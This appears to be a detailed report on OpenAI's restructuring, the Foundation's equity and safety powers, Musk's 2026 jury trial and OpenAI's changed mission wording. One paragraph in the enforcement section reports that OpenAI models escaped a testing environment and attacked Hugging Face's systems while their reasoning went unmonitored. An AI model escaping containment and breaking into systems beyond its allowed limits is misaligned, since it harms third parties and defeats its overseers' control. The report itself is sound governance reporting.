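The Foundation received 26% of the PBC's common equity, worth about $130 billion, according to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI called the extra equity "significant" but did not disclose the number of shares. California's memorandum does not mention the 26% or the warrant. In it, Bonta relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, while Jennings had advice from her own bankers.

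### What happened to the six safeguards

| Safeguard in the April letter | Result | Position after October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the purpose | Changed | True for safety and security; elsewhere the PBC's directors balance the two |
| Duty that attorneys general can enforce | Changed | They can enforce the Foundation directors' duties and the new agreements, but have no general power over the PBC |
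| Capped profits, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Ended | The Foundation has a 26% stake and a warrant instead |
| Independent majority on the board | Survived | The PBC must have one, but its own board decides who is independent |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Ended | AGI belongs to the PBC, subject to the Foundation's safety and appointment powers |
| Stop-and-assist clause | Survived, with weak legal force | The PBC must publish the Charter, but its certificate does not contain the clause |

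The loss of AGI ownership received less attention than the $130 billion, but it may matter more. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market, subsidised access to it or handed it to a public body. Microsoft can now use OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end earlier, in 2030 or when AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Not for Private Gain called the change "a poignant loss", though it accepted that nonprofit ownership of AGI would be hard to reconcile with a stock market listing.

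The settlement gives the stop-and-assist clause more protection than California's requirement to publish the Charter suggests. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the commitment as "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter to carry out its mission. One of Jennings's lawyers called this "one of the key concessions that we got". If the PBC ignored the clause, it would have a hard time arguing to Delaware that it had promised only to keep the Charter online.

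### The old claim and the new stake

The nonprofit's old claim was worth little unless OpenAI became enormously valuable. Reuters reported in 2023 that the nonprofit held about 2% of the for-profit's equity. It was also entitled to any returns above the other holders' caps. Its new 26% stake does not depend on those caps.

OpenAI has never published the maximum that investors and employees could together receive under the old caps, so this example uses a hypothetical $1 trillion. It leaves out the warrant and any later dilution for now.

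| Total returns OpenAI generates | Nonprofit under the old structure | Foundation with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Under the old terms, once the other holders had reached their total cap *K*, the nonprofit would receive the rest of the total returns *V*, or *V* − *K*. Its new stake is worth 0.26 × *V*. The two are equal when *V* is *K* ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times the total cap. If the other holders could receive $4 trillion, the nonprofit would do better with the new stake until total returns reached about $5.4 trillion.

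The warrant reduces the Foundation's loss in the best outcomes, but it would have to be extraordinarily large to eliminate that loss. With a $1 trillion cap, the Foundation would need 80% of the company to match its old claim at a $5 trillion valuation, and 90% at $10 trillion.

Which deal is better for the public depends on how likely those outcomes are. Suppose OpenAI will generate either $1 trillion or $10 trillion. On the figures above, the old claim has the higher expected value if the chance of $10 trillion is more than about 4%. People who think AGI is coming soon should probably put the chance higher than that. But the Foundation can sell shares and start giving money away now, while the old claim might have paid almost nothing for decades.

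The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's value grows tenfold within 15 years, so the Foundation has a financial reason to want OpenAI to move quickly. But its safety committee is supposed to stop releases when the risks are too high. *Not for Private Gain* warned that the financial incentive could bias the committee's decisions.

### The Foundation's share today

The 26% figure is probably out of date. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If it issued new shares for the whole amount, the older shares now make up about 85.7% of the company ($730 billion of $852 billion). Not for Private Gain (2026) calculated that the Foundation's stake would then have shrunk from 26% to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. If investors had bought only existing shares from other holders, the Foundation would still own 26%, worth $221.5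 billion. OpenAI has not published an updated percentage, and an initial public offering would probably reduce it further.

The Foundation's latest tax filing, which covers the period only to the end of 2025, valued its equity at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion. The total of $167 billion made it the largest American charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

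Dilution does not affect the Class N shares, so the Foundation still appoints every PBC director. But it makes it slightly easier for other shareholders to remove directors, which requires a two-thirds shareholder vote. If each share carries one vote, opponents of the Foundation need about 90% of the remaining votes when it holds 26%, and about 86% when it holds 22.3%. Even 86% would be very difficult to get. The other shareholders can also remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

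### What the critics won and lost

The critics probably changed the outcome. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to leave the nonprofit as a shareholder with a grants programme. By October 2025 it had agreed that a committee of the nonprofit could stop any model release, and that shareholders' interests would not count in safety decisions. The nonprofit's reported stake had risen from about $30 billion to $130 billion, though part of the increase came from OpenAI's higher valuation. The attorneys general also got a list of specific promises they could enforce, which they had never had before. A breach of one of these promises, such as a missed reporting deadline, is easier to prove than a claim that the directors misjudged what benefits humanity.

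There is also a strong case against the settlement. The nonprofit used to manage the whole business for the public's benefit, and now it can overrule managers only on safety and security. It has lost the excess profits and the ownership of AGI, through which everyone was supposed to share in OpenAI's success. Whitmer has said that the result looks much better than the December plan but is, in some sense, a catastrophe compared with what OpenAI was meant to be in 2015.

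The Foundation's remaining control may also be less independent than it looks. In September 2026 nine of its ten directors also sat on the PBC's board. If they approved a reckless decision as PBC directors, the main remedy would be for the same nine people, acting as Foundation directors, to remove themselves from the PBC's board. The settlement requires annual training on their separate duties, but this seems unlikely to solve the problem. The power to appoint directors also protects whoever holds it. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk, who had just bid $97.4 billion.

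Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the board's dismissal of the chief executive in November 2023, although the board could not make that decision last. But Weissman is right to judge the nonprofit's control by whether directors use it, because a power they never use gives the public little protection.

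### Enforcement since the settlement

Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is the best evidence that the new system has had some effect. He said that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. He did not publicly say which models he meant or what had worried the committee, so the delays might have been important or fairly routine.

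That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI was not monitoring the models' written reasoning during those tests. The company restarted cyber tests on July 7, three days after agents crashed an internal server.

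The settlement left safety decisions like these under the Foundation's oversight. OpenAI said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation, but Not for Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff. Taylor testified that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation, although the nonprofit's most valuable remaining power is to stop unsafe releases.

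In September 2026 the coalition checked OpenAI's record on 20 commitments. It rated five as met and could only presume compliance with another eight, because the relevant meetings, contracts and training were private. It rated three as possibly broken:

- the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions;
- the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources;
- the requirement for an independent majority on the PBC's board.

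The coalition has campaigned against the restructuring from the start, so its ratings are a critic's view, though it gave OpenAI credit where it could. OpenAI could settle several of the doubts by publishing the contracts.

OpenAI had also not yet appointed the second Foundation-only director or published its first annual report on the mission, though neither was due until late October 2026. In July it added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. Jennings had said after the settlement that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", but the coalition's September review mentioned no lawsuit by either attorney general to enforce the agreements.

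## The trial of Musk's claims in 2026

The two attorneys general settled with OpenAI, but Musk, a donor who ran a competing laboratory, took his case to a jury. He accused OpenAI of betraying its mission. The trial began in federal court in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. It ended on May 18, when the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had misused his donations.

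### What Musk claimed

Musk first sued in a state court in February 2024. He filed the federal case on August 5 that year and added Microsoft as a defendant on November 14. Three claims went to the jury, as Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, sets out:

- Breach of charitable trust, against Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation. Musk said they had taken money he gave for one purpose and used it for another.
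- Unjust enrichment, against the same three and OpenAI Group. Musk said they had profited from his gifts at the charity's expense.
- Aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, against Microsoft.

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in cash, though Fortune (2025) had earlier put the total at around $45 million. He said he gave the money so that OpenAI would develop AI safely, as open source, and for humanity's benefit rather than anyone's private gain.

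According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that a gift to a charity can create a trust if it is made for a specific purpose, but not if it is made for the charity's general purposes. She contrasted a donation to a hospital for research on a particular disease with a donation to the hospital generally.

This distinction made Musk's case harder. OpenAI's whole purpose was to develop AI for the public, so a gift "for safe AI that benefits humanity" looks a lot like a general gift to OpenAI. The most specific condition he described was open source, but the certificate of incorporation said only that OpenAI would "seek to" release its technology that way "when applicable". To win, Musk had to show that he and the other founders had agreed to firmer terms than those in the charity's legal papers.

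Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion if Musk had won. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and the for-profit business dismantled. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. Wazzan attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk, partly because he had supplied so much of its money before he left in 2018. The judge let Wazzan testify, but said she was deciding whether his method was reliable enough for a jury to hear, not whether she agreed with it.

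### What the judge said in March 2025

Gonzalez Rogers had already considered the trust claim once, when Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's restructuring. She refused in early March 2025 because an applicant for an injunction has to show that he will probably win, and she thought the existence of a trust was a toss-up.

The two sides had given the judge little evidence. No contract or gift document set out the terms of Musk's donations, Courthouse News reported, so his claim rested on emails among the founders. She rejected OpenAI's argument that there was "no evidence" of any specific commitment. She called the emails "highly suggestive", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, but she also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

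The judge was more favourable to Musk on the consequences. If OpenAI were using the public's money to turn a charity into a for-profit company, she wrote, the harm would be "significant and irreparable". She offered to hear the trust claim that autumn because of the public interest, although the full case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School took her to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence. That seems a fair reading, and it means that Musk's supporters were mistaken when they took her opinion as an endorsement.

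### How the case narrowed

The judge threw out many of Musk's other claims in May 2025. That August she dismissed three more for good, two of which accused OpenAI of racketeering, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). In the same order she allowed OpenAI to pursue its own claims against Musk over his takeover bid and his public attacks. In January 2026 she rejected a last attempt by OpenAI and Microsoft to avoid a trial.

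Musk then dropped his fraud claims three days before jury selection (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). This simplified his case but removed the claims that depended most on whether the founders had been sincere. The trial would therefore not settle Markov's charge that OpenAI's leaders had used the Charter to deceive people all along.

The jury's role shrank as well. In March the judge had planned a single trial, but by late April she had split it into liability and remedies phases, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). The nine jurors would advise her on liability, and she would decide the remedies alone. She didn't have to follow their verdict, but said she probably would.

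### Evidence the judge kept out

Two pretrial rulings helped Musk by keeping OpenAI's witnesses from telling jurors some publicly reported facts. In US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the witnesses could mention OpenAI's negotiations with two state attorneys general, but not that the officials had reviewed the restructuring and declined to oppose it. Witnesses could also say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about Altman's dismissal, but could not cite WilmerHale's findings.

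Other rulings helped OpenAI. Musk's lawyers wanted to use posts in which a former OpenAI executive discussed why he had left. The posts were dated May 17, 2024, the day Leike published his complaint about "shiny products." The judge excluded them as hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert. Musk's lawyers replied that they wanted the posts only to show that Musk had no reason to discover OpenAI's transformation earlier. The judge pointed out that, by his own account, Musk had concluded that OpenAI had been transformed and hired lawyers to investigate in 2023.

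The most contested ruling concerned Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who had backed Encode's brief. Musk hired him as an expert on AI safety. The judge let him testify that AI was a transformative technology with substantial risks, and that companies had strong incentives to pursue AGI despite them. OpenAI had objected that he had no opinion on its own safety practices. She answered that general evidence about AI's dangers could still help a jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit.

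She excluded Russell's opinion that the risks could become catastrophic because it drew on other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, which he did not adopt as his own, and because she thought it would prejudice the jury. When Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked during the trial what Russell could discuss, she replied that existential risk was outside the trial's scope. She did not allow the word "extinction", according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*.

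This made legal sense, because the terms of a gift made in 2016 do not depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be, and OpenAI could not easily cross-examine Russell about numbers that came from somebody else. But many of the insiders who accused OpenAI cared about its structure mainly because they thought AGI might kill everyone, and the jurors had to assess a safety mission without hearing that reason.

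### Former insiders on mission and safety

Musk testified over three days from April 28. He told the jurors that his case was simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity." He also presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, did not dispute that AGI was dangerous. Through hours of questions, Savitt suggested that Musk had wanted to profit from AGI at least as much as his co-founders did, and that Musk worried about safety most when someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

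Rosie Campbell was a more useful witness on safety because she had worked on it at OpenAI and had no company of her own to promote. She testified on May 7 that when she joined in 2021, OpenAI was focused on research and people commonly talked about AGI and safety, but over time it "became more like a product-focused organization". She worried that the directors who arrived after Altman's reinstatement had less safety experience than the ones they replaced. After OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024, she could have looked for another job there, but saw none that would let her continue the same work. She thought it would be hard to achieve the mission if nobody did that work.

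OpenAI's lawyers responded by asking Campbell about money. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she accepted that OpenAI probably needed significant funding. According to The Mendocino Voice, she agreed that commercial products required huge amounts of computing power, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

These answers are consistent if building AGI and making AGI go well are different goals. Under the Charter, helping someone else reach a good outcome would also fulfil the mission, and it might cost much less than staying at the cutting edge. Campbell's evidence showed a change in priorities that she had seen herself, but it could not show that the change was wrong, because the Charter supports both approaches.

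Former directors also testified, mostly about why they had dismissed Altman in 2023. McCauley also said that she had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit designed to resist investors' pressure. By 2023, she said, there were growing doubts about whether the board was really overseeing the business, when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, testified that the charity had given up significant value twice, when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and again in the 2025 restructuring, without properly assessing what it was getting in return. Randall Jackson, one of OpenAI's lawyers, attacked his expertise, saying he knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer answered that he did not need to know about AI to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities.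 Jackson's main point was that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion, and he asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer said the nonprofit could have had more money if the board had done its job.

Neither man fully answered the other's argument. A charity's directors cannot excuse a bad deal by showing that the charity is still rich. But without an estimate of how much better a careful board would have done, it is hard to tell whether the charity lost a lot or almost nothing.

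Joshua Achiam, by then OpenAI's "chief futurist", gave evidence that hurt Musk. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that he described a tense meeting of 50 to 60 employees in February 2018, the month Musk left the board. Piedmont Exedra reports that a young safety researcher warned Musk at an all-hands meeting that racing towards AGI could be unsafe, and that Musk called him a "jackass". The researcher appears to have been Achiam.

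Achiam still worked for OpenAI, which gave him a reason to help its case, but he had publicly criticised its subpoenas of nonprofits only months before. His story undermined Musk's claim to have been the founder who cared about safety, but it had no bearing on how OpenAI treated safety after Musk left.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised Musk that it would remain a nonprofit forever. One of them, Sarah Eddy, told the jury that his $38 million came with no conditions, so he did "not have a charitable trust to enforce".

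They also argued that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. Savitt asked Musk about emails, written before OpenAI's founding in 2015, in which he discussed whether a for-profit would be better. By 2017 all the founders believed they needed a for-profit arm to pay for researchers and computing. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk then demanded control, stopped his funding when they refused, and tried to fold OpenAI into his company Tesla. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman said Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Altman told the jury that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI.

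Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) summarises Musk's own account, in which he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it. This account did not help him much here, because objecting to the size of his share does not clearly show that he objected to the for-profit itself.

OpenAI's lawyers argued, third, that the lawsuit was another way for Musk to damage a rival. He had launched xAI, a for-profit competitor, about a year and a half before he filed the federal case, and in 2025 he tried to buy the nonprofit's assets with a group of investors. The judge had ruled before trial that xAI was "highly relevant" to Musk's credibility and financial incentives.

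This was good evidence against Musk, but it is much less persuasive as a defence of OpenAI's conduct. A charity's assets must serve its purpose whatever a founder privately wanted in 2017, and Musk could be right about a breach even if he was a jealous competitor. Molo compared the for-profit arm to a museum's gift shop. A donor can approve of a gift shop without agreeing that it may take over the museum and sell the Picassos. He argued that the 2023 Microsoft deal amounted to selling the Picassos, because it gave Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of its profits. He also pointed to the fortunes that insiders had made, and to OpenAI's deals with companies in which Altman and Brockman had invested.

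Because so few documents covered the terms of the gifts, both sides focused on the witnesses' honesty. Molo began cross-examining Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In closing, Molo told the jurors that OpenAI could not win unless they believed Altman. Eddy said that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman, and that nothing and nobody supported Musk, as Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported.

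### The limitation dates

In the end, OpenAI won on a defence that did not require the jurors to trust Altman about the charity at all. A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing. It protects defendants from having to answer old accusations after memories have faded, and it stops people from saving up a claim until it is most useful to them. The clock for Musk started when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim he could bring. Counting back from the date of each complaint gives these cutoffs:

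| Claim | Date filed | Time limit | Too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | August 5, 2024 | 3 years | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | August 5, 2024 | 2 years | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | November 14, 2024 | 3 years | November 14, 2021 |

Much of what Musk complained about happened before the first cutoff. His direct donations stopped in 2017. He received a term sheet for the for-profit company in 2018, and Savitt suggested that Musk's trial testimony about how much of it he had read differed from his earlier sworn account. OpenAI set up the capped-profit company in 2019 and made deals with Microsoft that year and in 2021. In September 2020, Musk posted on Twitter that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, cited that post repeatedly because it came almost a year before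 the cutoff for the trust claim and more than a year before the one for the claim against Microsoft.

Musk replied that he had come to understand the situation slowly. The Ringer (2026) reports that he described three "phases", the last of which began around 2022, when he became convinced that OpenAI was enriching itself. According to FindLaw, he said he concluded then that OpenAI was operating as a for-profit business worth $20 billion. He had no objection to the Microsoft deals of 2019 and 2021, but Molo called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color".

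This account would have put the trust claim well within its deadline and the unjust enrichment claim closer to its own. If Musk should have known about the enrichment in June 2022, for example, the trust claim was on time but the unjust enrichment claim was about two months late. Any finding that he should have known before August 2021 would end both claims.

OpenAI's limitation defence required its lawyers to argue that Musk should have seen a possible claim years earlier, while they also argued that he had never had a good one. These arguments are consistent, since a person can have notice of a bad claim, but emphasising the warning signs too much would have made OpenAI's own conduct look worse.

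Musk's side faced a similar difficulty. The more clearly his lawyers showed that OpenAI had turned commercial in 2019, the harder it became to explain why he waited until 2024 to sue. They had to convince the jury that OpenAI had clearly betrayed its mission, and also that this had not been obvious to Musk at the time, even though he was a co-founder with close contacts inside the company.

### Why the jury never reached the merits

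The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 on the morning of May 18 and had a verdict by 10:23. They answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form. They answered yes to Question 1, whether Musk had brought the trust claim too late. Following the form's instructions, they then skipped to Question 3, whether he had brought the unjust enrichment claim too late. They answered yes again, which under the instructions meant skipping the remaining questions and signing the form.

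The jurors therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether Microsoft had helped. They also skipped two of OpenAI's other defences, laches (the argument that Musk's delay had unfairly harmed the defendants) and unclean hands (the argument that his own misconduct should bar him from relief). The Ringer points out that both sides had agreed in advance to the verdict form, which put timing first.

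Some news reports made the verdict sound broader than it was. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) said the jury had found that OpenAI and its leaders did not breach a trust, but the jury made no such finding. Daily Journal reported that Microsoft also won on limitation grounds. According to Chakraborty's account of the form, the jurors never considered Microsoft's deadline, and the claim against it failed because the trust claim had failed. The cutoff of November 14, 2021, which Cohen had worked hard on, therefore made no difference.

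The lawyers disagreed about what the jury had decided. Savitt called the verdict "substantive" and said it meant that Musk had been sitting on his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. Jurors may have believed that, but the verdict required only that Musk should have known about his claims in time. Molo called the decision technical and stressed that the jury had made no finding on the trust. He was right about the finding, but "technical" understates the verdict, because the jury unanimously rejected his client's account of when he learned of the alleged betrayal.

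Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims. She had twice refused to dismiss the case over timing, because the two sides disagreed about the facts and she wanted a jury to hear them. She now said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". She had been hearing Wazzan's evidence on remedies when the clerk interrupted, so she never ruled on his $134 billion figure.

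Musk was asking for the money to go to the nonprofit. If his claims had merit, the nonprofit lost its chance to recover up to $150 billion because a donor it had not chosen to represent it waited too long. That should bother people who care more about the charity than about Musk, since limitation periods make more sense when the person who delays is also the person who loses. The verdict did not bind the attorneys general, but they had already decided not to oppose the restructuring.

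### Where the appeal stands

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) reported that he complained of a "calendar technicality". Molo planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal immediately, because many of Musk's other claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending in the same case.

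The appeal would be difficult. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge hinted as much, since timing was a question of fact. Appeals courts usually accept findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, but they decide questions of law for themselves. Musk would probably have a better chance arguing that the jury applied the wrong legal test, for instance on when the time limit starts to run if a trustee breaches a trust in stages. Because his lawyers agreed to the verdict form, he would find it harder to challenge the order of the questions.

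The dismissal still stood in late November 2026. On November 26, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, described the Oakland case as one Musk had lost and mentioned no appeal ruling. The report mainly covered his next case against OpenAI, which is due before a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027. In that case, two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September. The dispute is about competition, so a win for Musk would not establish anything about OpenAI's charitable mission.

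### What the evidence did outside court

The trial helped OpenAI's critics much more than the verdict did. In *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California required the lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m., and the court streamed audio of the trial from May 4. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Piedmont Exedra that although OpenAI won, "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" was now permanently in the public record.

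The most embarrassing exhibit was a journal Brockman kept in OpenAI's early years. In one entry he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out of it. In others he considered how he might make a billion dollars. He told the jury that the mission had always been his first priority and that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

The journal is better evidence of motive than of a breach. It shows that one founder was thinking about personal wealth while he ran a charity, which critics had suspected but could not prove. The "morally bankrupt" entry, though, is at least as much about fairness to Musk as about the charity, and a person can want to be rich and still be sincere about wanting to benefit humanity.

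Sworn testimony also gave critics stronger evidence than they had before. Until the lawsuit, much of the case against Altman came from anonymous sources, a vague board statement and reporters' accounts of documents. In the lawsuit, Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all described his conduct under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could question them. Some of their claims came out weaker, as Sutskever's did when he admitted how much he had heard second-hand, but those that held up are harder to dismiss as gossip.

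The founders' emails and testimony weakened the idea that OpenAI began as a pure charity and was corrupted later. By 2017 its leaders, including Musk, were already planning a for-profit arm, and OpenAI did not publish the Charter until April 2018. Critics have a poor case when they say that OpenAI betrayed the Charter by having a commercial business, because the people behind the Charter already expected to need one. Their case is better when they object to who controlled that business and who got rich from it. OpenAI promised in the Charter to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. Yet until the trial, the public did not know that its president, who had chaired the charity's board until November 2023, had a $30 billion personal stake in the company that the board was supposed to restrain.

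## Changes to the mission's wording and the dismissal of safety researchers in 2026

On April 26, 2026, the day before the Musk trial opened, OpenAI published a new statement of its aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out five principles and left out the stop-and-assist clause. By then, OpenAI had also dropped the word "safely" from the mission in its tax filings. An employee who wanted to hold the company to its commitments in 2026 therefore first had to work out which ones still applied.

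### The mission in OpenAI's tax filings

OpenAI's nonprofit must briefly describe its mission in its annual tax return, and the Internal Revenue Service can use that description to judge whether the nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the descriptions from 2016 to 2024.

In 2016 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to advance digital intelligence for the good of humanity, without having to make money for investors. It also wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly. It dropped the part about openness in 2018. In 2021 it replaced advancing digital intelligence with building general-purpose AI. In 2022 it added "safely", making the mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and it kept that wording for 2023. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, OpenAI reduced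 the mission to a single sentence: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but her transcriptions show the word only in 2022 and 2023. Every version before 2024 did, however, mention building "safe" AI and describe OpenAI as free of the need for financial return. The 2024 version dropped both ideas along with the word "safely".

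In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, took the change as a sign that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safe products. He noticed it while OpenAI was facing several lawsuits over the safety of its products, including claims of wrongful death. He argued that it will be hard to hold either the Foundation's board or the PBC's accountable for safety because neither organization's mission mentions it.

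He is right about the wording but probably overstates the importance of the change. OpenAI had used the shorter sentence in its certificate of incorporation since 2020, so the 2024 tax return adopted the wording of its existing legal mission. The Delaware Department of Justice, which has the power to enforce that mission, describes it as including AGI's "safe development and distribution". The PBC's directors also have a separate duty on safety under the 2025 settlement. In its announcement of the restructuring, which Gioino quotes, OpenAI explained that the words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal".

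The 2024 wording fits the stop-and-assist clause slightly better than the earlier wording did. In the filings from 2021 to 2023, OpenAI's mission was to build general-purpose AI, which it could hardly fulfil by helping someone else do so first. Under the 2024 wording, as under the Charter, a rival's success could count toward the mission. In September 2026, *Not for Private Gain* complained that OpenAI still sometimes described its mission as building AGI.

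### The Charter beside the new principles

Altman's five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They partly overlap with the Charter, but some of the commitments are quite different.

| Subject | Tax filings | Charter (2018) | Altman's principles (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity" (2022–2023); ensure AGI benefits all of humanity (2024) | Ensure AGI benefits all of humanity | The same as the Charter |
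| Money | No need for financial return (until 2023); nothing (2024) | Primary duty to humanity; minimise conflicts of interest | Heavy spending on computing serves universal prosperity |
| Safety | Safe AI (until 2023); nothing (2024) | Do the research required to make AGI safe | Make safe systems; err on the side of caution when uncertain |
| A careful rival close to AGI | Nothing | Stop competing and start assisting | Expect periods of collaboration with other AGI projects |
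| Power | Spread AI's benefits widely (until 2023); nothing specific (2024) | Avoid uses that unduly concentrate power | Resist concentration; make key decisions democratically |
| Openness | Share plans openly (until 2017) | Publish less over time, but share more safety research | Explain when, how and why the principles change |

Altman goes further than the Charter on power, writing that AI laboratories should not be the only ones making the key decisions about AI. But his post does not repeat the Charter's duty to humanity or its promise to minimise conflicts of interest.

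The closest equivalent to the stop-and-assist clause comes under resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the Charter in one way, because it allows for OpenAI slowing down even when no rival is ahead. But Altman is making a forecast, whereas in the Charter OpenAI wrote "we commit" and gave an example of a trigger. His sentence has neither, so it would be very hard to show that OpenAI had broken it.

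Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Altman's post omits this commitment but doesn't say that OpenAI has withdrawn it, and it doesn't mention the Charter. Altman also promises in the post that OpenAI will be transparent about changes to its operating principles, so using the same post to drop the commitment without saying so would break that promise.

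The omission is still noticeable because OpenAI used to advertise the clause. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the clause and the profit cap as parts of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025.

### Whether the Charter is still in force

The Charter is still in force in the sense that OpenAI publishes it as current and has promised two attorneys general that it will guide the PBC. OpenAI's website describes the Charter as the principles "we use", and Not for Private Gain found the clause still there in September 2026. But in a public policy agenda dated June 3, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guided its work. It hasn't said whether the Charter or the new principles take precedence if they conflict.

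Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the settlement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI can't release itself with a blog post. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears any dispute about the settlement.

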